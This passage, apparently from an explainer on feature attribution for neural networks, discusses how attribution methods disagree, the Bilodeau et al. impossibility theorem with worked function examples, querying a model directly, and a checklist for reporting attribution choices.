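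However, their limit on the score is loose. They allowed differences of up to 5 before the softmax, which can change the odds of a class by a factor of almost 150. An equal score also doesn't guarantee that the network used the same inputs. The function max(x1, x2) gives 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients assigns everything to x1 in the first case and to x2 in the second. The input that determines the output really does switch, although the Shapley values stay close to ½ and ½. Robustness alone also doesn't make a method useful, since a method that returned the same list for every input would be perfectly robust.

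It is also possible to alter explanations while the predictions stay the same.

### When methods disagree

Users often compare several attribution methods instead of testing one. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They found that 22 almost always compared several methods and 21 had encountered disagreements. The interviewees looked mainly at the top features, their order and their signs, and nearly all thought the sizes of the attributions could not be compared between methods.

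Krishna and colleagues defined measures of how much two attribution methods agree. If one method's top three features are, in order, income, debt and age, and another's are income, age and job, the methods share two of three features, so feature agreement is ⅔. Only income has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is ⅓. They applied these measures and rank correlation to six methods.

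| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, risk scores for criminal defendants | All 15 pairs of methods | Negative rank correlations in 10 pairs for multiple defendants |
| News articles, LSTM | Top 11 words | Rank agreement mostly below 0.1 |
| Photographs, by region | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation 0.001 |

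Disagreement tended to be stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make it harder for any method to find the true explanation. But some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. In the investor example, slopes and contributions rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct.

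Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another group of researchers and data scientists. In 86% of responses about resolving such conflicts, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP about two thirds of the time when it was one of the two methods.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different attribution methods agree when explaining their predictions. This may make a network simpler to explain, but it doesn't help with an existing network, and two methods can agree on a wrong attribution.

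Attributions can also differ between networks that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart recordings, reports an average correlation of just 0.52 between attributions for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. It presents this as a conflict with implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to networks that give the same output for every input. Two accurate networks may rely on different parts of the input, in which case faithful attributions should differ.

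*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this formally. Suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, always match in the data, and one network uses only x1 while another uses only x2. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for one network and x2 first for the other, so a method that must rank one input above the other can't be both faithful and stable across the networks. The paper proposes averaging the attributions over many networks, which gives the matching inputs equal credit. The average is useful for studying the data, but it doesn't show a rejected loan applicant which inputs were used by the network that made the decision.

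### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a different result, about what a user can infer from the attributions of methods that meet two requirements. Surveys tend to state this result loosely. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements.

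The user wants to know how the score would change if one input changed slightly, for example whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant. The difficulty arises even with a single input. If x = 1 and the reference input is 0, completeness alone fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0).

| Function | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| min(4x, 3 − 2x) | 1 | −2 |
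| max(x, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 |

The first three functions have the same attribution, but increasing x raises the first function's score, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's. The last function has an attribution of zero even though its score is rising.

The theorem extends this to many inputs under four assumptions:

- The method satisfies completeness, relative to the average score of the reference inputs.
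- It satisfies linearity in a limited sense. If the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input receives what its own function would receive alone.
- At least some reference values lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour near x, it must include models that behave this way there and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

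The proof takes any two behaviours near x, such as rising and falling, and constructs a model for each that depends on a single input. Linearity and completeness require that input's attribution to equal the model's score at x minus its average score on the reference inputs. Changing a model far from x can change this average but not the behaviour near x, so both models can receive the same attribution, and no rule that uses only the attributions can distinguish them.

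Let p be a rule's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and q its lowest chance over all models with the second. The theorem is that p + q ≤ 1, a bound that tossing a coin already reaches, with p = q = ½.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers the worst case over a whole class of models. It doesn't show that the attributions mislead users about most trained networks, and it doesn't apply to methods that lack completeness or linearity. The plain gradient, for instance, shows whether the score is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. The theorem also doesn't make the attributions wrong as a division of the score. In the first three rows of the table, the score did rise by 1 between the reference input and x.

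Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. With n = 2 and equally likely reference values of −0.8 and 0.8, the slope is positive if a > 0.5, but the attribution is positive only if a > 2.78, so the signs differ for 31% of the models. However, the stated conditions do not guarantee a rate above a quarter, because a single reference value of 0.8 also meets them and the signs then differ for only about 2% of the models.

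They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on single pixels in images.

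Part of the poor result on the first question comes from the experiment's use of a larger positive attribution as evidence that raising the feature would help. For a linear model, the attribution is w_i(x_i − x_i′), which has the wrong sign whenever the feature lies below its reference value. Dividing by x_i − x_i′ would recover w_i. The sign problem may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference input used each feature's minimum instead of its average. The theorem still holds, because it covers every way of using the attributions.

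### Asking the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the network on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, one can raise the income and look at the score to find out whether a higher income would help, or vary a watermark's pixels to find out whether the watermark matters.

The number of runs needed depends on how many features change together. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to detect a 1% change in the output when a feature changes by up to 5%. By their formula, five random trials detect this effect in one feature 92% of the time. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that detecting the effect over 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach is practical only for narrow questions or for networks whose structure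 permits a more efficient search.

Defining the question also settles some disputes about what counts as an error. One is whether suppressor variables, which affect the score but have no association with the label, should get credit. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists methods that credit them, including LIME, LRP, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. It also lists pixel-flipping, which is a deletion test, so such tests can't show that a method is unsuitable for finding inputs associated with the label.

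### Reporting the choices

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, based on their claim that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They want every study to report whichever of these five choices apply: the value function (the score assigned when some inputs are absent), the reference input, the path, the distribution of perturbations, and the conservation rule by which a method passes credit back through a network.

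In the two-input network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), changing the attribution method, the baseline or the integration path can change the attributions at (1, 1).

| Choice | One option | Result | Another option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value function, for Shapley values | Set absent inputs to zero | ½ and ½ | Average over the four black-and-white pairs | ⅛ and ⅛ |
| Reference input, for Integrated Gradients | Black | ½ and ½ | White | 0 and 0 |
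| Path from black | Straight line | ½ and ½ | Raise x1 first | 1 and 0 |
| Perturbations, for an additive fit | All four sets of inputs, equally weighted | ½ and ½ | Only sets with at most one input missing | 0 and 0 |
| Conservation rule | DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | ½ and ½ | LRP, biases in the denominators | 0 and 0 |

Reporting these choices would let other researchers reproduce an attribution and see why two studies of the same network disagree. They still would not know which choice suits their purpose, so a study should also include the question its attributions are meant to answer.
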